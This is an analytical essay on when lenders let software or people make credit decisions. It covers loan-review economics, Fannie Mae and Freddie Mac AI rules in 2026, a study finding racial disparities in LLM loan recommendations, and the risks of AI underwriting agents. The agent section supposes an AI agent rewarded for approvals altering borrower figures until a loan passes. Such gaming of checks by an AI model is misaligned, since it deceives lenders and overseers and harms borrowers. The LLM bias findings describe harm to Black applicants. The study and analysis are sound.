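Lenders in every market weigh whether a person's judgment is worth paying for, and they reach different answers for a credit card and a loan to a factory. If people keep tighter control as stakes rise, we would expect them to decide a larger share of cases as loans get bigger.

### Six kinds of loan

Lenders do not report human and automated decisions on a common basis, so the third column describes usual American practice, not a measured share.

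| Loan | Typical size | Who decides | Who loses if it goes bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | A few thousand dollars | Software, on nearly all applications | Mostly the card issuer |
| Personal loan | Thousands to tens of thousands | Software, on most applications | The lender, or investors who buy the loan |
| Small-business loan under $100,000 | Tens of thousands | Software at some banks, a banker with a score at others | Mostly the bank |
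| Standard mortgage | A few hundred thousand | Software rates the credit, people check the file | Usually Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA |
| Jumbo mortgage | Above $832,750 in most counties in 2026 | Often an underwriter, with a software rating to hand | The lender, or private investors |
| Corporate loan | Millions and up | Bankers and a credit committee | The bank, or a group of banks sharing the loan |

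Upstart, whose models rate personal loan applicants for banks and other lenders, reported that 91 percent of the loans made through it in 2024 were fully automated, meaning that its own staff did nothing between the first rate request and the funding. The figure leaves out applicants who never got a loan. The European bank that Berg and colleagues studied went further by not letting officers overturn ratings on loans that averaged €13,700.

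Banks disagreed most about whether scores should decide small-business loans. Berger, Frame and Miller (2005), in *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit*, studied large American banks that had begun to score these borrowers in the 1990s. They found that, for credits under $100,000, scoring was associated with more lending, higher average prices and greater average risk, and interpreted this as a sign that banks were lending to riskier borrowers they would otherwise have refused. Some banks let the score settle the application, while others of similar size, making loans of similar size, treated it as one piece of evidence. The effects differed between the two groups.

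Corporate lending decisions have stayed with people the longest. Treacy and Carey's 1998 Federal Reserve article, *Credit Risk Rating at Large U.S. Banks*, described how bank staff rated the risk of business loans largely by judgment, with statistical models as support.

### Loan size, volume, data or resale

The table seems to support the claim that human control rises with stakes, but the standard mortgage doesn't fit well. A family borrowing $300,000 for a house will usually get its credit rating from software, while a restaurant owner borrowing the same amount to open a second branch will usually deal with a banker who reads the accounts. Something other than the size of the loan must explain the difference.

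Part of the explanation is what a review costs and what it can save. A lender gains from a review if:

loan size × chance of default × share of the loan lost × share of losses the review avoids > cost of the review

Suppose a careful review avoids a tenth of expected losses. This figure is invented, and it excludes the profit lost when the reviewer refuses good borrowers.

| Loan | Size | Chance of default | Share lost | Expected loss | Saved by review | Cost of review |
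|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $5,000 | 4% | 80% | $160 | $16 | $50 |
| Small-business loan | $75,000 | 4% | 50% | $1,500 | $150 | $500 |
| Standard mortgage | $300,000 | 2% | 20% | $1,200 | $120 | $100 |
| Jumbo mortgage | $1.2 million | 1% | 20% | $2,400 | $240 | $100 |
| Corporate loan | $20 million | 1% | 40% | $80,000 | $8,000 | $5,000 |

A person should review the corporate loan but not the credit card. On the standard mortgage, review roughly breaks even. A lender that keeps the loan gains $20 from the review, but a lender that sells it spends $100 to save the buyer $120. On the small-business loan, review pays for itself only if it avoids more than a third of the losses. That would be hard for someone rereading a credit file, but perhaps not for a banker who has known the owner for years.

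Volume and data matter as well, because they determine whether a good model is possible. If a bank has 2,000 corporate borrowers and 1 percent default each year, its analysts have 20 defaults a year to learn from, spread over many industries. A mortgage buyer with a million similar loans and a 2 percent default rate has 20,000. Mortgages also come on a standard form, and the borrower's income, debts and house mean much the same thing in every file, whereas corporate borrowers such as a shipping company and a chain of dentists have far less in common.

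Resale alone cannot explain which credit decisions lenders automate. Card issuers keep most of the risk on their cards and still automate, because the loans are small and the data plentiful. Resale matters most for loans large enough that a lender with its own money at stake might want a person to review them. The size limit on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy offers a natural test. Mortgages of $830,000 and $840,000 put almost the same sum at risk, but in most counties the two enterprises can buy only the smaller one. If underwriters review the larger one more closely, the likely reason is that the enterprises cannot buy it.

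Nobody seems to have applied that test to the depth of review. In 2018 and 2019, lenders also used an automated underwriting system for most of the mortgages they kept rather than sold, so most lenders do not go back to manual underwriting when they lose the buyer.

Software can decide where data is plentiful and volume is high, and adding a person pays off where the lender's own exposure is large. The standard mortgage is mostly automated, although it is many times larger than the small-business loan, because resale reduces the lender's exposure. "Stakes" here means the stakes for the firm making the decision. A family wrongly refused a mortgage may wait years for a house, but the lender loses one fee, and the formula above does not include the family's loss.

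### Mortgage underwriting in 2026

People still make many mortgage lending decisions, though often far from the applicant. In June 2026, a small group of managers and analysts at Fannie Mae changed the credit risk threshold in Desktop Underwriter for every lender that uses the system. Fannie Mae told lenders on June 17 to expect a "moderate reduction" in approvals on files created from June 27, but its notes include no figures or formula (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update*, 2026).

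They had more room to do so than before, because Desktop Underwriter dropped its minimum credit score in November 2025. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that the old minimum only determined who could get a risk assessment, and that the assessment itself does not use the score. According to Fannie Mae's *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026), the company replaced the score with its own model in 2000, although it still needs scores for pricing and for investors. Fannie Mae expected dropping the minimum to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals.

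Underwriters must still apply a minimum credit score, which the software no longer does. Fannie Mae's policy archive lists a letter of November 4, 2026 that revises the rules for manually underwritten loans sold from February 2027, and those rules keep minimum credit scores and required reserves. The software may therefore approve a borrower with a score of 600 if the rest of the file is strong enough, while an underwriter who finds the same strengths by hand is still bound by the minimum.

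Staff also deal with information the software cannot match. The June update lets the system calculate income from a shorter history of bank deposits than before. When it cannot tie a stream of income to the borrower, it sends the lender the bank's description of the deposit. It also flags applicants who say they are first-time buyers but appear to have had a mortgage already, and the lender has to find out which is true.

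A U.S. News article republished by WTOP reported that Fannie Mae added machine-learning models to Desktop Underwriter in January 2026. These models find patterns in the data with fewer assumptions set by an analyst than an ordinary scorecard has. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026), first issued on January 28, lists no such change, so it is hard to tell how much of the rating now comes from these models. The older system had used statistical models of default for more than 25 years, although the article describes it as only checking whether applications met criteria.

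Lenders and their advisers make larger claims. Noah Kenney, a technology consultant, said in the same WTOP article that the online lenders Rocket Mortgage and Better "will approve you in eight minutes now". Better claims a median decision time of two minutes and 24 seconds, and 45 seconds at best, but does not say which loan files these figures cover.

The article compares them with a human approval that can take 45 days. The comparison is poor because documents, appraisal and closing take up most of those days. Freddie Mac was already advertising purchase decisions within minutes in 2002. Better's figure is new in an important way only if the software does more of the surrounding work before giving a decision, and the claim does not show that.

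Bankers quoted in the article were more cautious. Brian Grzebin, who runs mortgage lending at Univest, a bank in the mid-Atlantic states, uses AI to summarise complicated tax returns but said that "a human is making the decision". In a 2026 survey by the data company Cotality, 55 percent of consumers preferred to work with a person on a mortgage, up from 46 percent a year earlier.

Cost, however, gives lenders a reason to automate more. In Freddie Mac's data for 2023, making a loan cost about $11,600, of which roughly two-thirds, or $7,700, was labour. Credit decisions had been automated for nearly thirty years by then, but they had been only a small part of the staff's work. AI vendors are now selling software for the rest.

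### What the enterprises ask of lenders that use AI

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responded with rules on lenders' own AI. Freddie Mac's *Servicing Updates* (2025), a December 10 bulletin, announced a governance framework that took effect on March 3, 2026. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed on April 8. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026) reported that Fannie Mae's framework covers tools used by vendors and subcontractors as well as the lender's own.

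Fannie Mae's April letter requires lenders to have written policies, a named owner who reviews them at least once a year, and controls on vendors as strict as those on themselves. If Fannie Mae asks, a lender must disclose which kinds of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. The April text does not require a person to decide on a loan or to read one. Fannie Mae updated the letter on October 21.

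Freddie Mac went further, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two, *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. Lenders must test their systems for specific kinds of attack, commission internal and external audits against named security standards, watch for bias and declining performance, and separate duties between staff. Senior managers must approve the policies. HousingWire adds that lenders need documented roles and set routes for passing problems upwards. These duties fall on the organisation, and a lender could probably meet them all with software that handles most files unattended.

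Freddie Mac also requires lenders to cover its losses from their use of AI. This may do more than the audits to keep people involved, because it reverses the relief from liability that comes with an accept.

Suppose two lenders each use software to calculate a self-employed borrower's income from tax returns, and both results are $1,000 a month too high. One lender uses a tool that Fannie Mae has approved and follows its result, so the relief described in an earlier section covers the calculation, and the lender would lose that protection by changing the figure. The other lender uses a tool that Fannie Mae has not approved. It has entered a false income and may have to buy the loan back, so it has good reason to have someone check the figure.

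Similar duties already applied to the enterprises. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking* traces those duties to a 2022 bulletin on managing AI risk from the enterprises' regulator, FHFA, and says the same framework is now reaching lenders.

### The person the law seems to require

The Mortgage Bankers Association, the lenders' trade group, came out in favour of human involvement in June 2026. *Examining Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law*, written for it by the law firm Orrick, recommends human oversight, testing and documentation, according to Wolak (2026) in *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders*. The paper also notes that some broad definitions of AI already include Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector.

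National Mortgage News' *Wither AI* argues that the 2008 federal law on licensing loan officers applies to an "individual", meaning a human being, so an AI system needs no licence unless Congress amends the law. No federal law expressly requires a human loan officer either, but the paper concludes that the Truth in Lending Act and its regulation "effectively impose this requirement through disclosure mandates". It recommends assigning a loan officer to every loan, since telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system may not be enough.

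This requirement applies to loan officers, but automation displaced underwriters. A lender could follow the recommendation in full and name a licensed officer on every file, while software makes the credit decision and the officer has no power over it. Haydn Richards, a lawyer quoted in the article, expects examiners to want a person whom customers can reach and someone at the lender who is responsible when things go wrong, but neither person has to make the credit decision.

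The association also had a commercial motive. One of its members feared that "50 different states will regulate us 50 different ways". A day after the paper came out, the association's affiliate MISMO (2026) released FRAME, a toolkit for lenders setting up AI policies and controls. According to National Mortgage News, it includes an AI policy template, an inventory of AI systems and a risk assessment.

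### Language models as underwriters

Large language models, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT, can also read a loan file and recommend a decision. Donald Bowen and three co-authors tested how these models treat race, according to the abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. They took real loan applications, changed only the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models from three firms whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Two applications that differ only in race should get the same answer.

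The researchers made 6,000 test files from 1,000 real applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were widest for low credit scores and riskier loans, and they appeared in several generations of models. Lehigh University, where three of the researchers work, reported in 2024 that at a credit score of 640 the models approved 95 percent of white applicants and fewer than 80 percent of Black applicants. A Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval.

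Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 2 points among real applications that went through an automated underwriting system. This figure and the audit's cover different applicants, and the audit gave the models each applicant's race, which lenders are not allowed to use. A lender could leave race out, but a language model that reads whole documents will also receive names, addresses and perhaps bank statements, from which it might infer race. A scorecard with fifteen fixed inputs doesn't include that information.

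When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank significantly. This is encouraging, and the instruction is easy to add. But because one sentence changed which applications the models approved, a lender would have to test the wording as carefully as the model, and test again whenever either changed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently with or without the instruction.

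The researchers also found that the models, with no special training, made recommendations that correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. But as with GE's expert system, a model that agrees with underwriters may only be repeating their mistakes. Data on lenders' decisions cannot show whether the loans a model approves would be repaid.

WTOP notes that Rocket and Better use their own models, which may give different results. Zest AI, which sells lending models, claims to have raised approvals by 41 percent for Black applicants and 49 percent for Latino applicants while keeping risk constant. Without the matching figure for white applicants, it is unclear whether any gap in approvals narrowed.

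### From a scorecard to an agent

An AI agent is software that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. Today's agents are usually built on a language model. Rocket wrote in 2025 that it was building an "agent-powered conversational platform" to guide clients through a loan. The history of automated mortgage underwriting is a precedent for such systems only as far as they resemble a scorecard, and they differ from one in four respects.

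Desktop Underwriter returns a recommendation and a list of conditions. If it errs, the result is a wrong answer about one loan, which the lender may or may not act on. An AI agent working on a loan might write to the applicant, choose which pay stub to rely on, enter the income and resubmit the file after a refusal. Most of these steps affect the data that goes into the underwriting system, which is where the checks at Countrywide failed. An agent rewarded for approvals could change the figures until a loan passed, as officers at the European bank did, but in seconds and perhaps without anyone having told it to.

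Errors also add up over many steps. If an agent takes twenty steps on a file, with an independent 1 percent chance of error at each, about 18 percent of files will contain a mistake. A lender that tested each step separately would see a 1 percent error rate and might not expect the rate per file to be so high.

ICE Mortgage Technology's *The AI native mortgage* says that its AI will not make final decisions on approvals, pricing or disclosures, and that a person must authorise any movement of money in loan servicing. These limits are sensible, though this is a vendor's description of its own product. The software could still prepare everything the final decision is based on.

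Fannie Mae numbers and dates each version of its underwriting software. A file created under version 12.0 stays on 12.0 even if the lender resubmits it after the release of 12.1, so an analyst who later studies defaults can usually tell which rules approved which loans. The version number doesn't always identify the rules, though, because the June 2026 update changed the risk standard within version 12.1. Holden (2024), in *Providing Greater Certainty Through Enhanced Risk Management*, wrote for Fannie Mae that technical changes may allow more frequent adjustments. An agent built on another firm's language model can change whenever that firm updates the model or someone edits the agent's instructions, and the lender may have no record of either change unless it insists on one.

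**Lenders can count some of an AI agent's mistakes but not others.** Within about two years, a lender can compare a thousand default predictions with what happened to the loans. Staff can test some of an agent's work in the same way, for instance by recalculating a sample of its income figures from the tax returns. But if an agent answers a question so discouragingly that someone never applies, the lender has no record of the mistake.

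Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the loss when their own underwriting systems misjudge a borrower. No mortgage buyer has offered lenders similar protection for AI agents in general, and Freddie Mac has asked lenders to protect it instead. Insurers or AI developers may eventually offer lenders this protection. If they do, the mortgage record suggests that lenders will stop checking the agents' work much faster than any gain in accuracy would justify.

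Unlike scorecards, agents can also look for facts that nobody entered. An agent can read three years of business accounts, or ask the borrower to explain a run of missed payments. Underwriters rarely had time for that on an ordinary loan. If an agent did it well, some borrowers with thin or blemished credit files would get the individual consideration that manual underwriting offered unevenly at best.

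In *Why Mortgage's Regulatory Floor is an AI Moat* (2026), opinion columnist Sandeep Shivam expects this help to go to underwriters. He wrote that the most valuable uses of AI end with the underwriter finishing in a fraction of the time and "still signing their name to the result". Flagstar's false certifications showed that a signature is only as reliable as the review behind it. An underwriter who once read six files a day and now signs forty has about twelve minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and she will spend them on whatever the software shows her.

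### How writers on AI use precedents like this

The two readings of the mortgage record resemble a wider dispute about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations change slowly. They expect it to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect firms to keep control of AI out of self-interest, because an uncontrolled system makes too many costly errors to be worth using. Where competition would otherwise lower standards, they favour industry-specific regulation.

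They support the point about slowness with their own earlier research on software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance. Most of the systems they found used simple statistical methods with a few hand-picked inputs. Mortgage scorecards fit that description well, and lenders' continued caution with language models is consistent with the rest of the argument.

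The speed of adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. Automated underwriting was used for most applications within about seven years of its release, in a market where a mistake can lead to a family losing its home. They could reply that the models were simple and defaults were easy to measure, so lenders had less to learn than hospitals do. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because workload and the loan buyers' promise influenced most lenders more than the evidence on defaults did, and neither pressure depends on how dangerous the task is.

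*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they have needed human labour and participation to function. As AI replaces people in more roles, that need weakens, and so does people's influence over these institutions, even if no AI system ever rebels or seizes power. Competition pushes each firm or government to replace people too, because those that keep them fall behind.

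Lending is a small example of the mechanism. When banks needed underwriters, an applicant with unusual circumstances could explain them to someone with the power to act on them. Once banks no longer needed underwriters, applicants lost that chance, though nobody intended this.

The example gives only limited support for so broad an argument. Applicants kept some of what they had under the old system, and lenders had been more willing to listen to some applicants' stories than others, as the Boston figures on race showed. Institutions also kept the power to reverse course. The FHA brought back human underwriting for some loans, though it could not make lenders want to exercise judgment.
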